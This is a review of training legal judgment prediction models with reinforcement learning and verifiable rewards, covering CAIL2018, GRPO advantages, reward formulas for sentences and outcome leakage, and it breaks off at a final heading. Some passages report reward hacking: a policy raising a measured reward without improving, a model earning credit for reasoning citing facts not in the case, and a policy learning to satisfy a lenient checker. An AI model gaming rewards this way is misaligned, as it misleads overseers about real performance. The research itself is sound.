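# Court outcomes as verifiable rewards for training legal reasoning models

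## Predicting judgments and learning from checked answers

Legal judgment prediction means predicting a court's decision from a description of the case. Researchers have worked on it for decades, in recent years mostly as a classification problem, assigning a label to a text. Since 2025 a number of groups, many of them in China, have instead used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that comes from mathematics and programming. A large language model writes out its reasoning and a predicted decision. The researchers then compare the prediction with the court's decision and adjust the model to make matching answers more likely.

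### The prediction task

In the criminal version of the task, the model receives the facts of a case. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists the outputs as the applicable law articles, the charges and the term of imprisonment. These depend on each other because the articles define the offence and the offence limits the sentence. If a case has several defendants, each needs a separate set of answers. The label is the court's decision as recorded in the judgment, excluding the court's reasons.

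In civil cases, a party makes a claim and the court grants or dismisses it, so there is no charge or prison term to predict. For Indian cases, *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) instructs the model to answer 1 if the court is likely to uphold the appeal or petition and 0 if it is likely to dismiss it. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) assembled 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. The model reads the facts and the claim in each case and predicts the final order.

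Much of the training work nevertheless uses Chinese criminal cases, which the dataset *CAIL2018* did a lot to make possible. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built it by collecting 5,730,302 criminal documents from China Judgments Online, where the Supreme People's Court publishes court documents, and keeping only the judgments. Chinese judgments have a standard layout, with separate parts for the parties, the facts, the court's view and the result. This let the researchers use the facts as input and extract the law articles, charge and prison term from the result with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text of a predictable form. In one entry, the facts about a defendant named Hu are paired with Article 234 of the Criminal Law, the charge of intentional injury and a term of 12 months.

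Xiao and colleagues dropped every case with more than one defendant, every charge or article that occurred fewer than 30 times, and the first 102 articles of the Criminal Law, which do not concern particular charges. That left 2,676,075 cases, 183 articles and 202 charges. The ten most common charges cover 79.0% of the cases, and the ten rarest cover 0.12%. A simple neural network in the same paper named the right charge 97.6% of the time, but its recall, averaged over all charges with equal weight, was 21.4%. A model can therefore be highly accurate on this dataset while failing almost completely on rare offences.

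Prison terms were harder to predict than law articles or charges from the start. *Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of the competition for which the data was released. The top team reached a micro-averaged F score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.96 on both articles and charges. On terms, no listed team scored above 78 out of 100, even with partial credit for near misses. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the many factors that affect a sentence, such as the defendant's age or the sum of money involved. *RLJP* (2025) still found lower scores on terms in its experiments, and suggests that judges' subjectivity may be part of the reason.

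Researchers still use CAIL2018, usually after filtering it further. For its sentencing model, *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) removed death sentences, life sentences and terms of zero, then all cases with several charges or articles, and sampled 82,138 cases from the rest. *JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same general procedure to judgments from 2024 to 2026, because the older documents may no longer reflect the current mix of cases or how courts write.

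Attempts to calculate verdicts long predate these datasets. The earliest work that Zhong and colleagues cite is Fred Kort's 1957 mathematical analysis of the United States Supreme Court's right-to-counsel cases. Statistical studies of small groups of cases followed, then text classifiers with hand-chosen features, then neural networks. TopJudge (2018) modelled the dependencies between articles, charges and terms, LADAN (2020) focused on articles that are easy to confuse, and NeurJudge (2021) added the circumstances of the case. All of them were classifiers designed to select labels without arguing for them.

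### Rewards that a program can check

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible token. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model being trained a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses. Supervised fine-tuning changes this distribution by training the model to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own complete responses, called rollouts, and the training program makes each one more or less probable according to a score, the reward. A reward is verifiable if a program can compute it by checking the answer against a reference or a rule, without a learned model of human preference.

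This kind of training became popular in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took a base model without supervised fine-tuning and rewarded it only for a correct final answer and the correct format. A rule compared the boxed answer to each mathematics problem with the known result, while a compiler and a set of test cases checked the programming solutions. The reward did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew longer and included more checking and revising of earlier steps.

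DeepSeek-AI left learned reward models out of this stage because it had found that they invite reward hacking in long training runs, where the policy learns to raise the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The company therefore fine-tuned the main model, DeepSeek-R1, on a few thousand readable examples before the reinforcement learning.

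Law seemed a natural next field because it has many recorded answers but very little recorded reasoning in a form that a model can imitate. Kang and colleagues observe that most datasets for judgment prediction supply facts and final labels but little supervision for the steps between them. *LegalDrill* (2026) describes the cost of having experts write those steps at scale as prohibitive. The *LexPro-1.0 Technical Report* (2025) gives a similar reason for turning to reinforcement learning, which is that nobody can realistically label millions of legal documents by hand. A reward that checks only the outcome can use the millions of labels in CAIL2018 as they are.

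Such a reward is outcome-only, meaning that it depends on the final answer, and perhaps its format, but not on the reasoning trace (the text the model writes before the answer). A process reward scores the steps or content of the reasoning, alone or together with the outcome.

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Legal∆*, were among the first to apply this method to law. They fine-tuned a model on 450 reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1, then ran reinforcement learning on 6,981 examples from CAIL2018 and a second legal dataset. In a comparison using only the ordinary reward for format and correctness, reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy in predicting sentences, its weakest task, from 45.1% with fine-tuning alone to 56.2%. Scores for predicting articles of law and charges rose by less than two points.

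It is less clear how much fine-tuning contributes. Kang and colleagues report that a 3-billion-parameter model had an F score on articles of 0.451 before training, 0.782 after reinforcement learning alone and 0.873 after fine-tuning alone. But they used 239,515 cases for fine-tuning and 9,691 for reinforcement learning, so the amount of data may explain as much of the gap as the method does. In Dai and colleagues' larger model, leaving out fine-tuning slightly improved the scores on articles and charges but lowered the score on sentences by almost ten points. Most groups now use both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

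### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which was used to train DeepSeek-R1. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) count it among the mainstream methods. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO a year before DeepSeek-R1 as a less resource-intensive version of Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm that needs a second model, roughly the size of the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops the second model and compares each attempt's reward with those of the policy's other attempts at the same question.

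Training on a case begins with a group of rollouts. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 per question, DeepSeek-AI 16, Dai and colleagues six and Kang and colleagues five. The program scores every rollout, subtracts the average reward of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for the case of the defendant Hu, with a reward of 1 for the right charge and 0 for any other. Six rollouts correctly end in intentional injury and two wrongly end in negligent injury. The mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75, and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433, about +0.58, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.75) / 0.433, about −1.73. The update makes the correct rollouts more probable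 and the wrong ones less probable, with each wrong rollout weighted three times as heavily as each correct one.

The same reward of 1 can thus carry very different weight, depending on how the rest of the group did. If a share p of the group is correct, the advantage of a correct rollout is √((1 − p)/p) and that of a wrong one is −√(p/(1 − p)). For a group of eight this gives:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
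|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |

The first and last rows follow from the subtraction. When all eight rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so every difference is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as in *AgentMath* (2025). The advantages are then zero, and the rewards for that case don't change the policy. This happens whether the policy always gets the case right or always gets it wrong, even though a case it always gets wrong might have been instructive. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Points that every rollout earns, such as those for correct formatting, also cancel out in the subtraction,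 so training depends on differences between the rewards for the policy's answers to the same case.

With an outcome-only reward, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If one of the six correct rollouts carefully compared Hu's conduct with Article 234 and another guessed, every token in both gets +0.58. Shao and colleagues also tried a process version, in which a separate model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on.

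The last part of the algorithm limits how far a single batch can move the policy. Sampling is slow, so a training program typically draws many rollouts at once and makes several updates from them, and by the later updates the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them. GRPO tracks this with a ratio ρ, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. For each token the program maximises the smaller of two quantities:

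ρ × advantage, and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage

Clipping replaces any value of ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. Kang and colleagues use ε = 0.2 as the base value in their experiments. At that setting, a token from a correct rollout adds nothing more to the objective once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token from a wrong rollout adds nothing more once its probability has fallen by 20%. DeepSeek-AI warns that a low ε cuts off the learning signal for many tokens and a high one can make training unstable.

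To limit how far the policy drifts over the whole run, the program also subtracts a penalty that grows from zero as the policy's probabilities diverge from those of a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from which training started. The penalty's weight was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.001 in both DeepSeek-R1 and Kang and colleagues' legal models. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Some newer variants, including those in *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum*, omit the penalty to allow more exploration.

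### What the recorded answer stands for

These steps are the same for any subject. The algorithm needs a number for each rollout, and it handles a 1 for a correct sum the same way as a 1 for a correct charge. But the reference answers come from different sources. The answer to a math problem doesn't depend on who checks it, and a second solver can prove a mistake in the answer key. The 12 months in Hu's case are one court's decision. Where the law allows a range, another judge might have given 10 or 14 months on the same facts, and no calculation would show either sentence to be wrong.

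Some researchers have changed the data or the checker for such reasons. Lee and colleagues kept only judgments whose final order follows from the law, and left out those in which the judge has discretion, such as a choice of any term between six months and two years. That rule would exclude most of what CAIL2018 records about sentencing. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), the model translates law into a formal language, and the reward comes from a verifier that scores the translation rather than from a court. Most work since 2025 keeps the verdict as the answer key, so the reward measures agreement with courts. It is an open question whether a model trained this way learns to apply the law to the facts or to predict what courts do, including when they get a case wrong.

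## How a judgment is turned into a reward

A training program scores a model's answer against a short record of what the court decided, because it can't compare the answer with the whole judgment. The record is written so that code can match it against the answer. The researchers who build the dataset choose which parts of the decision to include, how to write them and how much credit to give an answer that is close but not exact. Any part they leave out has no effect on the outcome reward.

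### From the document to the label

An example from Kang and colleagues shows how little of a judgment remains in the dataset. During a village road project, a man quarrelled with his neighbours over where to put drainage pipes and pushed one of them, who fell and broke his right leg. The dataset records the court's decision as three entries: Article 234, intentional injury, and the number 12, for a sentence of 12 months.

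To make such records, the researchers collected criminal judgments and removed duplicates, documents with missing fields or badly truncated facts, and cases with several defendants. As in CAIL2018, the facts became the model's input and the stated outcome supplied the labels. Collaborators with legal training helped extract both, because the raw documents mix procedure, facts and findings in free text. The program keeps only the first 2,048 tokens of each input. This shortens fewer than 0.1% of the new cases but about 4.2% of the CAIL2018 cases that Kang and colleagues use for testing.

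The next step is to normalise the judgments. One court may write "one year" and another "twelve months", and a program that compares text would treat these as different penalties. Kang and colleagues therefore gave each article a standard identifier, mapped the various wordings of a charge to one name and converted each penalty to a number. Their dataset has 192 charges and 176 articles.

The three entries don't record fines or whether the sentence was suspended, so a model gains nothing by predicting either. They also leave out the court's reasons. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep more of the document in *LegalOne*. They use text patterns to split each Chinese judgment into facts, reasoning and decision, and link the statutes it cites to a legal database. They then turn the parts into fine-tuning tasks, such as working out the reasoning from the facts. But they discard documents that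 the patterns can't split, as well as cases that a language model scores below 3 out of 5 for the completeness or complexity of the facts, so the training cases are tidier than the ones courts hear.

The list of articles in a record depends on the dataset's rules. In the drainage-pipe case, the trained model's reasoning cites Article 67, which allows a lighter punishment for a defendant who surrenders voluntarily, but the record lists only Article 234. Article 67 could never appear as a label in CAIL2018, because it is one of the 102 articles that Xiao and colleagues removed. Kang and colleagues' records average only 1.04 articles per case. A model that listed Article 67 in its final answer could therefore lose credit even if the court applied it.

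### Scoring the answer

The model has to put its prediction where the program can find it. In Juris Policy Optimization (JPO), the training method that Kang and colleagues propose, each response has a four-step reasoning trace followed by a block containing the articles, charges and sentence. The program reads the prediction only from this block, so a correct charge that appears only in the reasoning doesn't count. If the model doesn't follow the required layout, it loses some of the format reward, and the other reward terms may fall to zero because the program can't extract an answer.

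The outcome part of the reward is a weighted sum:

outcome reward = a₁ × format + a₂ × articles + a₃ × charges + a₄ × sentence

The format term checks the layout of the response. For articles, the program multiplies precision, the share of predicted articles that are correct, by recall, the share of recorded articles that the model found:

articles = (number correct / number predicted) × (number correct / number recorded)

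It scores charges in the same way, and an empty prediction earns zero. For the sentence, it uses the size of the error relative to the court's sentence:

sentence = exp(−k × |predicted − recorded| / recorded)

Kang and colleagues set k to 3. A perfect prediction earns 1, and the reward falls towards 0 as the error grows.

Suppose a court convicts a defendant of theft under Article 264, also applies Article 67 because he turned himself in, and sentences him to 18 months. Suppose too that the dataset keeps both articles. The model uses the correct layout and predicts Article 264, theft and 12 months.

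| Term | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Format | correct layout | 1 |
| Articles | 1/1 × 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Charge | 1/1 × 1/1 | 1 |
| Sentence | exp(−3 × 6/18) = exp(−1) | 0.37 |

If the four terms have equal weights, the total is (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.37) / 4, or about 0.72. JPO then multiplies the outcome reward by 0.75 and adds separate rewards for the reasoning.

Multiplying precision by recall is stricter than using the usual F score, which would be 0.67 for the same articles. It also discourages the model from listing every article that might apply. If the model had named both correct articles and two unnecessary ones, recall would be 1 and precision 1/2, so the reward would again be 0.5. Most records in Kang and colleagues' data have a single article, and naming an unnecessary article alongside it halves the reward.

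Adding the terms together has a less welcome effect. Imagine a second response to the theft case that calls the crime fraud, cites Article 266 and predicts 18 months. It earns nothing for the article or the charge, but full marks for the format and the sentence, so its total is 0.5. A judge arrives at a sentence by way of the offence. In this sum, the number of months earns the same credit whatever offence the model had in mind. (One of JPO's rewards for reasoning does check whether the sentence is plausible for the predicted charge.)

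The format term also affects training less than its weight suggests. Once fine-tuning has taught the model the layout, nearly every rollout gets the format point, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

In the drainage-pipe case, the trained model predicted the right article and charge, and a sentence of 10 months. The sentence term is exp(−3 × 2/12), or about 0.61, which makes the total about 0.90 with equal weights. The model's reasoning starts from about a year and reduces it to 10 months on the grounds that the defendant surrendered and confessed, but neither appears in the facts printed in the paper. The outcome terms would give the same 0.90 if the surrender were real, because they don't depend on whether the reasoning is true.

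### Partial credit for prison terms

Exact matching works well for charges because they come from a closed list and each predicted charge is either right or wrong. Some charges are easier to confuse than others, but a prediction of fraud is still wrong if the conviction was for theft. When a case has several charges, the product of precision and recall gives partial credit for predicting some of them correctly.

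With prison terms, exact matching would score predictions of 11 months and 10 years as equally wrong when the court imposed 12 months, even though the first is much closer. And if every rollout in a group missed the exact term, they would all earn the same reward, and GRPO would learn nothing from that group. The table compares three ways of scoring five rollouts that predict different terms for a 12-month sentence: an exact match, a 10% margin like the one Li and colleagues use, and JPO's formula.

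| Predicted months | Exact match | Within 10% | JPO's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 36 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

If only the sentence reward is counted, exact matching produces no update. With the 10% margin, the prediction of 11 months has an advantage of +2.0 and the others each have −0.5, so training discourages the near miss of 10 months as strongly as the prediction of 36. JPO's formula gives advantages of +1.17 to 11 months, +0.57 to 10 and 14, −0.77 to 18 and −1.54 to 36, so the model can improve on a case even if none of its predictions is right.

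A percentage margin is especially strict for short sentences. With a 10 per cent margin, a model that predicts in whole months must be exactly right on any sentence below 10 months, because 10 per cent of the sentence is less than a month. The median sentence in Kang and colleagues' data is 7 months, so on cases like theirs the margin would make no difference about half the time. For a sentence of 60 months, any prediction from 54 to 66 months would be within the margin.

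JPO's formula also measures errors in proportion to the sentence. A prediction that is off by six months receives a reward of 0.22 on a 12-month sentence, 0.37 on the 18-month sentence in the theft example, about 0.74 on 60 months and 0.86 on 120. This is reasonable if the aim is to get the general scale of punishment right. It is less obviously reasonable from the defendant's point of view, since six extra months in prison are just as long when added to a five-year sentence as to a one-year sentence.

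Dividing by the court's sentence also means that the same error in months lowers the reward more when that sentence is shorter. Predicting 12 months when the court imposed 18 earns 0.37, while predicting 18 when it imposed 12 earns 0.22. A model that can't tell which is right therefore does better by guessing low, which matters most where judges disagree about similar cases. The formula can't score death or life sentences, which have no length in months, or a term of zero, which would mean dividing by zero. Researchers have to drop these cases, as *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* does, or assign them an arbitrary number.

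### Which judgments a program can check

Partial credit is one way to deal with a judge's discretion. Lee and colleagues instead tried to limit LEGIT, their Korean dataset, to orders that are "deterministic" by law, so that a prediction would be either right or wrong.

First they selected civil and administrative cases by document number, which left out criminal sentencing. Then they removed every judgment containing any of four expressions chosen by a lawyer: compensation for damages, negligence rate, liability rate, and compensation for pain and suffering. In such cases a judge often has to decide how much each side was at fault for an accident, or how much money someone's suffering is worth. The remaining cases still cover a wide range, including claims for repayment of loans, disputes over corporate tax, and attempts to cancel transfers that a debtor made at the expense of creditors.

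A keyword filter is easy to run and reproduce, but it is crude. It removes judgments that mention damages only in passing and misses discretion described in other words. Lee and colleagues' instructions to the lawyers who checked their scoring include an example in which a plaintiff argues that an administrative penalty was too harsh for a minor violation. The court can only uphold or cancel the penalty, so the order is easy to check. But whether the penalty is too harsh is a matter of degree, and two careful judges could disagree.

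The filter also does not remove uncertainty about the facts. In one LEGIT case, the beneficiary of an insurance policy sues for payment after a death. The insurer has to pay if the death resulted from a sudden, fortuitous and external accident, so the court has to decide whether the cause was choking or an existing medical condition. Once it has decided, the law determines what it must order. But the court has to weigh conflicting evidence to reach that decision, and the label depends on how that court weighed it. "Deterministic" therefore fairly describes the last step in these cases, but not necessarily the steps before it.

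Some cases can't be answered from the information the model receives. Lee and colleagues inspected 50 of the 24,106 training cases and judged 46 answerable, three partly answerable and one unanswerable. In the partly answerable cases, important numbers such as sums of money were blacked out in the original judgment. In the unanswerable case, most of the facts were in attachments that the dataset doesn't include. Under an outcome-only reward, a wrong answer to such a case scores the same as any other wrong answer.

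Checking a civil order is harder than comparing two article numbers, because a model can express the same result in many ways. For example, the order might require the defendant to pay a certain sum with interest from a certain date. Lee and colleagues therefore use a second language model to check whether the model's answer matches the recorded order. They instruct it to compare the amount, the date from which interest runs and the type of dismissal, and to ignore litigation costs. The outcome-only version of their reward gives 10 points for a matching order and none for any other, and deducts 5 points for faults such as repetitive text.

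This reward is verifiable in the sense that it has a reference answer and doesn't measure human preference, but the checker can make mistakes. Lee and colleagues asked two groups of Korean lawyers to score 44 responses on both the order and the legal issues behind it. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between the two groups of lawyers was 0.87. Agreement with the lawyers was between 0.62 and 0.74 for the GPT and Gemini models, and only 0.20 for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model.

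Gemini-2.0-Flash, the model whose errors Lee and colleagues examined in detail, also tended to be more lenient than the lawyers and sometimes accepted a legal concept that was merely similar to the right one. These figures cover the scoring of issues as well as orders, so they don't give the error rate for orders alone. Still, leniency is a problem in training because the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever the checker accepts. Lee and colleagues used different models as checkers for training and testing, so that a policy that had learned to satisfy the training checker wouldn't automatically score well in testing.

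### What different projects take from courts

Court decisions are often only one ingredient in a legal model's training. Li and colleagues trained LegalOne, a family of Chinese models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, in three phases. They began with about 100 billion tokens of text, 60% of it legal, including judgments, statutes, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned the models on 500,000 examples, some legal and some general. The last phase was reinforcement learning on five tasks in order of difficulty:

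| Task | What the reward measures |
|---|---|
| Recite a statute from its name or article number | Overlap with the official wording |
| List the provisions that apply to some facts | F score against a reference list |
| Answer questions about legal documents, with 16 options each | Whether the choice is correct |
| Predict the judgment from the facts | Agreement with the court's decision, as judged by a language model |
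| Draft a legal document | Score from a model trained to apply a rubric |

The first task takes its answers from legislation, and the third uses questions that a model generated. The tasks follow this order because a model that misremembers the law will carry the mistake into everything it does afterwards. Only the fourth task directly rewards agreement with a verdict. A language model compares the prediction with the court's decision, using separate instructions for civil, criminal and administrative cases. For prison terms, fines and periods of probation, it accepts a prediction within 10% of the court's figure, which Li and colleagues describe as an allowance for judicial discretion.

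Li and colleagues train with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but change the average that they subtract from each reward so that longer responses count for more. Suppose a correct response has 1,000 tokens and a wrong one has 3,000. The ordinary average reward is 0.5, but the average over all tokens is 0.25. Before any further scaling, the correct response's advantage is therefore +0.75 instead of +0.5, and the wrong one's is −0.25 instead of −0.5. Li and colleagues argue that the ordinary average exaggerates the penalty for long wrong answers and the reward for long correct ones.

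The models were tested on JEC-QA, a set of questions from China's national legal qualification exam, and LexEval, a collection of legal tasks ranging from memorisation to ethics. The table shows their scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | JEC-QA before | JEC-QA after | LexEval before | LexEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 39.78 | 41.24 | 57.07 | 60.56 |
| 4 billion | 53.83 | 55.68 | 66.11 | 67.59 |
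| 8 billion | 56.37 | 62.36 | 68.32 | 71.19 |

Every model improved. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more from this phase. This was true on JEC-QA, but on LexEval the smallest model gained the most. These results also cannot show how much the verdicts contributed, because the comparison adds or removes all five tasks together.

Cai, Zhao and colleagues' *Unilaw-R1* (2025) is trained much like the models that use verdicts, with fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Its answers, however, come from multiple-choice questions in JEC-QA and China's National Judicial Examination rather than from courts. Cai and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning for the questions, used another model to filter and partly rewrite it, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the results. They then used 8,000 questions with answers but no reasoning for reinforcement learning.

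The reward for each response has three parts. A correct examination answer scores 1, a correct format scores 1, and a language model awards 0, 1 or 2 points for what the researchers call legal validity, which includes applying the rule to the facts in proper order and citing the law correctly. The weights are 0.9 for the answer and 0.1 for each of the others, so the maximum reward is 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.2. A response with a wrong answer can receive at most 0.3, while one with a correct answer in the right format receives at least 1.0, even if its reasoning scores zero. The language model's score therefore mostly serves to separate responses that have the same answer.

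On the researchers' own test of 800 examination questions, the original model scored 29.9%, a fine-tuned version 33.3%, a version trained with reinforcement learning 35.6%, and the final model, which went through both stages, 39.5%. When other agents reviewed and revised the final model's responses at test time, its score rose to 50.5% after one round and 51.0% after three. Cai and colleagues also report that adding the validity reward made training converge faster and reach higher accuracy. Success with examination questions doesn't show that a model would learn equally well from verdicts, because examiners write questions so that the stated facts lead to one defensible answer, while courts must decide the cases they are given, sometimes on facts that the parties still dispute.

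Two other projects change what the model learns from. *Judge-R1* uses whole judgment documents, which include the court's reasons as well as its decision. A whole document can't be checked by simple matching, as an article number can, because two good drafts can share very little wording. *ReGal* applies Proximal Policy Optimization, the older algorithm that GRPO simplified, to Indian cases, with feedback from an AI model. It scored below supervised baselines, which is disappointing for reinforcement learning in law. But its cases, algorithm and source of reward all differ from those in the Chinese work, so the result doesn't show whether rewards taken directly from verdicts would have done better.

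## Case descriptions that give the outcome away

In most datasets for legal judgment prediction, the facts and the label come from the same judgment. The judge describes the facts while explaining the decision, so the wording may reveal the outcome. This problem, called outcome leakage, lets a model receive the full outcome reward without working out what the law requires. It is one source of shortcut learning, in which a model reaches correct labels through cues that correlate with the answer but are not legal grounds for it.

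### Facts written after the decision

A judgment's facts section is the court's selective account of what happened, though it can look like a neutral record. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) explain in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that the parties usually give conflicting accounts and revise them in reply to each other. Witnesses may also change their accounts at the hearing. The court has to decide which version to believe, and it then describes only the facts that matter under the rules it considers relevant. This text is written after the hearing, so a lawyer advising a client beforehand can't consult it.

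Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, distinguish three tasks that researchers often call prediction. Outcome identification means finding the result in a text that states it. Outcome-based categorisation means matching a decided case to its result using parts of the judgment that aren't supposed to state it. Forecasting means predicting the result using only material that existed before the decision.

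Researchers who intend to do classification can end up doing identification by accident. In an early study of the European Court of Human Rights, Aletras and colleagues (2016) left some of the court's arguments in the input, including references to the outcome. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) write in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* that this made the study's results too optimistic.

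Few papers that claim to predict court decisions forecast them. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 such papers, 78 of them about Chinese courts, and found only 12 that used suitable data. Those 12 reported scores between 56% and 79%, while many of the others reported over 90%. Medvedeva and McBride also list CAIL2018 among the datasets that are of little or no help for forecasting, because its inputs come from judgments. Models trained on CAIL2018 by reinforcement learning are therefore learning to classify decided cases.

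Judges settle the facts before applying the law, so a court's own findings are a reasonable input if the aim is to teach a model the second step. It still matters whether the findings describe what someone did or already contain the legal conclusion.

### The same cases before and after judgment

The European Court of Human Rights publishes some documents long before it rules, which makes a direct comparison possible. For roughly 15 to 20% of applications, it sends the government concerned a summary of the complaint with questions to answer, often years before the judgment. Medvedeva and colleagues trained models to predict whether the court would find a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights, using these early documents for one version and the facts sections of the final judgments for the other. They used the same cases for both versions, training each model on older cases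 and testing it on the following year's.

The table shows macro-averaged F scores (macro-F1) for one of their models, a neural network that processes each fact separately. Macro-F1 gives each possible outcome equal weight, however common it is.

| Year of the test cases | Facts from the judgment | Documents from before the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
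| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

In the first four years, the model did far better with text written after the decision. The researchers also tried a simpler model that counts words and phrases. The neural networks generally beat it on the judgments but had no real advantage on the early documents. Much of their advantage therefore came from the way judgments describe facts.

The results for 2020 don't fit. Medvedeva and colleagues compared the length, vocabulary and mix of countries in that year's cases with earlier ones and found no explanation. They also checked whether predictions from the judgments were better because the facts sections were slightly longer, averaging about 2,000 words against 1,800. Cutting those sections to the length of the early documents made little difference.

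Hindsight may not explain the whole gap, though. The early documents summarise only the applicant's side, while the judgment also covers the government's response and the court's investigation. A model that reads the early documents therefore has less relevant information as well as fewer accidental clues. To measure the effect of the clues alone, researchers have to compare the same text with and without them.

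### The Employment Tribunal study

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, did this with decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, where one judgment often decides several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. Their dataset has 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. For each claim, the input is a few words naming it, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the case averaging about 81 tokens. The summaries came from *The CLC-UKET Dataset* by Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024), who deliberately left explicit information about outcomes out of the input.

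A language model labelled the 32,030 training claims as wins, losses or other outcomes, such as an order for more evidence. A human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims from the full judgments. Two law PhD students specialising in employment law then predicted the test outcomes from the same short inputs as the models and marked any input that revealed the result. For 289 of the claims (25.6%), at least one student marked the input, even though a language model had been told to leave out the outcome.

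The best models reached a macro-F1 of about 0.62, compared with about 0.51 for the students. DeepSeek, a language model that received instructions but no training on these cases, scored 0.54 with five examples in its prompt and 0.47 with none. (Watson and colleagues write that every model beat the students, but 0.47 is lower than their score.)

This is not good evidence that the trained models understood employment law better than the students. The models had learned from thousands of labelled claims, while the students' instructions suggested spending about a minute and a half on each. The labels also count a settled or withdrawn claim as a loss, and a lawyer who assessed the merits correctly could still have no way of knowing that the parties would settle.

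All but one of the trained models did better on claims whose descriptions leaked the outcome. The exception used single words, and it probably didn't benefit because most clues are phrases. For example, "claimant failed to" often introduces a finding against the claimant, while "failed" alone can describe many other things.

For a closer look, Watson and colleagues took their best simple model, which used 5,000 three-word phrases. They asked DeepSeek which of the phrases might disclose the result, and it picked out 200, or 4%. The researchers then ran three experiments, with these scores out of 100:

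| Model and data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model with all phrases | 62.27 |
| New model trained only on the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| Original model, flagged phrases removed from the test | 60.85 |
| Model retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |

Judging by the mix of outcomes in the whole dataset, a model that always predicted a loss would score about 22. The 200 flagged phrases alone therefore provided about 85% of the original model's improvement over that baseline. But removing them before training lowered the score by only 0.65 points. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use leaked cues when these are available, but can learn from other useful signals when they are removed.

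These results are compatible because the same information can appear in several places. If "claimant failed to" disappears, a model may still have the overlapping phrase "failed to establish". Some of the retrained model's score may therefore come from leaks the researchers missed, or from some kinds of claim succeeding more often than others, rather than from legal reasoning. With 1,128 test claims, differences of about a point could also be partly due to chance.

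A more basic problem is that people don't agree on what counts as a leak. A law professor and a law PhD candidate independently checked 30 of the phrases and agreed on 22 (73%). DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on only 53%. The model strongly associated the phrase "unauthorised deduction from" with winning, for example. This may be a finding that an employer wrongly withheld wages, but it also closely resembles the name of a common type of claim. If such claims often succeed, the phrase would help predict outcomes without giving away the result of any particular case.

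The phrases also seem to help where the students saw no leak. A model that predicted every marked claim correctly and guessed a loss for all the rest would score about 51, assuming wins and losses were equally common in both groups. The flagged phrases scored 56.07. Either the students missed many subtle clues or the list includes many phrases that aren't leaks. Watson and colleagues argue that the list only has to contain enough revealing phrases for the experiments to work. That is a fair argument if the aim is to show that shortcuts exist, but the exact size of their effect remains uncertain.

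### What an outcome reward reinforces

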